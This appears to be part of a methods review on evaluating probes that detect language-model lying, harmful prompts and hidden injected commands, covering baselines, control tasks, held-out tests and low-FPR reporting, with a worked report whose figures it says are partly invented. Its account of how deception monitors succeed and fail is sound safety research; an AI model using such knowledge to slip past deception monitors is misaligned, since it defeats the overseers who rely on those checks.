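Comparing a probe with text-only classifiers is more informative when the test cases contain misleading words. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 requests of this kind to test probes that identify which capability a request calls for. The probes were right 79% of the time, and three text-only classifiers were right about 62% of the time.

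Testing a conversation classifier without the response shows how much its performance depends on the prompt. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* tested its five fine-tuned classifiers this way. Four of them still had AUPRCs of 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 with the response. The fifth, Llama Guard, fell from 0.885 to 0.052, barely above the chance level of 0.036. But all five were trained on full conversations, and the researchers note that a classifier trained only on prompts might do better. A proper baseline therefore has to be retrained on prompts alone.

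A plainly prompted language model is the hardest baseline to run fairly, because its results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Fomin tested Llama 3.1 8B with four wordings of an instruction to find malicious commands hidden in documents. Recall ranged from 11% at a 1.4% false positive rate (FPR) to 93% at an 18.9% FPR. With the best usable wording, the model caught 46% of these attacks at a 3.5% FPR, while Fomin's probe caught 68% at the same FPR. A study should therefore try several wordings and compare the model with the detector at the same FPR.

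A prompted model can also score poorly for reasons unrelated to how well it classifies. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI, which did worse than the best open models because the companies' systems blocked some of the requests. The blocked requests make these monitors weak baselines, though a developer who had to use the same services would face the same problem.

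### Blind baselines

Research on membership inference (detecting a model's training data) shows what can happen when nobody runs such baselines. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" attacks that never use the model. These attacks beat the best reported attacks that did use it on eight published test sets, five of which are shown in the table.

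| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | recall at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg | recall at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | recall at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI | recall at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | recall at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

In WikiMIA, the texts in the training data come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the others come from pages about events after 2023. Looking for dates in the text alone reached 52.3% recall, and counting words increased recall further.

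LAION-MI was designed to prevent this by using image captions from the two groups that were hard to tell apart on average. A few unusual captions still revealed their group, and those few matter most at a 1% FPR. Matching the classes on average is therefore not enough for a detector that will run at a low FPR, and its baselines should be tested at that FPR too.

Das and colleagues conclude that the existing evaluations provide no evidence about whether models leak their training data. That is fair for these test sets, but a method that loses to a blind baseline may still have information the baseline lacks. To check, one can train one classifier on the baseline's score and another on both scores, then compare them on new data to measure what the method adds. For a deception probe, the blind baseline would be a classifier given the transcript but not the activations.

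### Control tasks

A probe with thousands of weights might also fit labels that have nothing to do with what the model represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this, using probes that label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can do this only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

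| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words, so the linear probe's result is better evidence about ELMo.

The method works because the same words recur in the training and test data. Whole conversations seldom recur, so a probe trained on random labels for conversations will be near chance on new ones, and any probe that does well on the real labels will look highly selective. Random labels also can't expose a confounder. A deception probe that reads only the system prompt will look highly selective because it does well with the real labels and badly with random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a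 sign that the model really encodes the property, but that inference is too strong when the data has a confounder.

A control works better if it preserves the suspected confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied probes that predict whether activations copied from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. A probe that detected only position would score equally well with real and shuffled labels, but AUROC was higher with the real labels, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen.

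Researchers could test a deception probe in the same way by shuffling labels among answers with the same system prompt. If all the answers under each prompt have the same label, the shuffle changes nothing and selectivity is zero, which correctly shows that the data can't separate lying from the prompt.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks because activations contain the identity of the word, so a probe can get a random label from them without being especially good at memorising. Its own probing method was 74% accurate on a control task, which would make it the least selective method tested, but its other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can encode the labels using the activations.

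### Tests that break a shortcut

Baselines show that a shortcut is available. Finding out whether a detector depends on it requires test data in which the shortcut no longer works.

| Test | What a high score rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs with the same prompt or subject | Reading what the pair shares | Other differences within the pair, such as a stock refusal |
| One shared prompt for lies and honest answers | Reading the prompt | Tracking obedience or how likely an answer is |
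| One model as the author of both classes | Recognising the model | Reading the subject or the wording |
| Whole datasets held out of training | Relying on quirks of a single dataset | Relying on quirks that all the datasets share |

Hollinsworth and colleagues built pairs that pass the first three tests. They selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, and added a hint towards a different answer. They then ran each hinted prompt up to 16 times and got both an answer that followed the hint and one that kept the model's original choice. Both classes therefore come from the same prompt and model. The best probes scored close to the maximum on most of the larger models, though a probe could also succeed by detecting which answer the model gives a higher probability.

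The reverse test changes the suspected cue and keeps the label constant. After honest and deceptive instructions, Jayabahu inserted responses that made no claim and so could not be lies. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, so a high score on instructed lies does not by itself show that a probe detects lying.

When Fomin held out whole datasets, accuracy fell by 12.5 points on five collections that contain both classes, so one-class collections can't be the only cause. The results also vary between models in ways ordinary tests don't predict. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of one collection of attacks on agents, while the probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

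The drop can be worse for deception. In one replication with five models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes had mean AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from their own training dataset and 0.468 on other datasets. These small models were reading text written by a larger model, so the result may not apply to the larger model.

Testing on a held-out dataset is less informative if that dataset was made with the same methods as the training data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on other language models' hypotheses than on human ones. Language models also wrote many recent safety datasets, so a second dataset may contain the same shortcuts as the first. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the new dataset may be harder or define harm differently.

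### A worked report

Here is how a full report might look for a probe like the one Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed at Apollo Research. The recall of 73.2% at a 1% FPR is the figure Cooney and colleagues found after correcting the threshold. The other test results are invented.

Each response gets one score, the mean over its tokens. The test set has 500 lies and 10,000 honest answers to similar questions, so the base rate of lies is 4.8%. The thresholds come from another 10,000 honest answers of the same kind. At the 1% threshold, there are 366 true positives, 134 false negatives, 100 false positives and 9,900 true negatives. Accuracy is 97.8%, compared with 95.2% for always answering "honest".

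| Target FPR | Honest answers flagged | 95% interval for FPR | Lies caught | Recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 440 | 88% | 85% to 91% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 366 | 73.2% | 69% to 77% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% | 190 | 38% | 34% to 42% |

The report should also give these recalls for the strongest text-only baseline and for a prompted language model. Bayes' rule then gives the precision at several base rates. The table also includes the 96% recall originally reported at a 1% false positive rate.

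| Base rate in use | 5% FPR, 88% recall | 1% FPR, 73.2% recall | 1% FPR, 96% recall | 0.1% FPR, 38% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 43% | 49% | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 7% | 9% | 28% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.10% | 0.4% |

Correcting 96% to 73.2% lowers precision only modestly but raises the number of missed lies from 40 to 268 in every 1,000. The 96% column is probably too favourable, because its true FPR was likely above 1%.

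The intervals matter most in the last column. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, uncertainty in the FPR alone means the precision could be anywhere from 17% to 41%. The FPR estimate is based on just ten false alarms, so a report that gave only the 28% figure would greatly overstate how certain the precision is.

### What recent studies put first

Studies from 2025 and 2026 lead with different figures, often for good reasons. Cooney and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because it gives lies and honest answers equal weight regardless of their shares in the test set, and they also report AUROC. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* leads with AUPRC and F1, on the grounds that they matter more than AUROC or accuracy when under 4% of cases are harmful.

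*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) reports AUROC and recall at a 1% FPR, using a half-positive test set so that the imbalance in the training data won't skew the results. But neither figure depends on the base rate, so the main effect of balancing is to leave fewer negatives for measuring the 1% FPR. The two figures can also move in opposite directions. With ten or fewer positive training examples, adding many negatives raised AUROC on an unfamiliar type of spam by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031.

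Hollinsworth et al. and Zhang et al. report AUROC most prominently and add recall at a low false positive rate. Zhang et al. explain that a high AUROC "does not ensure high sensitivity under stringent false-alarm constraints".

### Objections to reporting base rates and low FPRs

One objection is that nobody outside a company knows the base rate, and the company may treat it as confidential. A report can get around this by giving precision for a range of base rates, as above. It can also state the base rate at which the detector would reach a chosen precision x:

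p = x × FPR / (x × FPR + (1 − x) × TPR)

For the probe with 73.2% recall at a 1% FPR, half of the flags are right if 1.3% of responses are lies, and one in ten is right if 0.15% are. A company can compare these rates with the rate in its own traffic without publishing anything. Outsiders can compare them with published rates, such as OpenAI's for ChatGPT. These comparisons don't account for changes in recall or FPR once the probe is in use, so the range should also cover several plausible values of both.

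Small test sets are a more serious obstacle. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' Roleplaying test has only 84 honest dialogues. A probe that flagged none of them could still have an FPR of 3.5%, so a recall "at 0.1% FPR" measured on those dialogues would be meaningless. A report should give the lowest FPR that the data support, with its upper bound, and leave the stricter rows empty. Adding benign cases is easy when ordinary traffic is the right comparison, but harder when the comparison must be honest answers given under pressure.

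The last objection is that a field progresses faster when everyone reports one comparable number. This has some merit, because AUROC uses every pair of cases and so is usually steadier than recall at a low FPR, which can change greatly when a few scores cross the threshold. That makes AUROC useful for choosing between versions of a probe during development. Recall at a 1% FPR isn't automatically comparable either, as the differing replications of the Goldowsky-Dill probe show.

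A single number is a poor basis for deciding whether to use a detector, so a report should also give the operating point, which takes only a line. For Zhang and colleagues' probe, that line could be "AUROC 0.979; 7 of 37 falsifying trajectories caught (18.9%, 95% interval 9% to 34%) at a 1% FPR per neutral turn."
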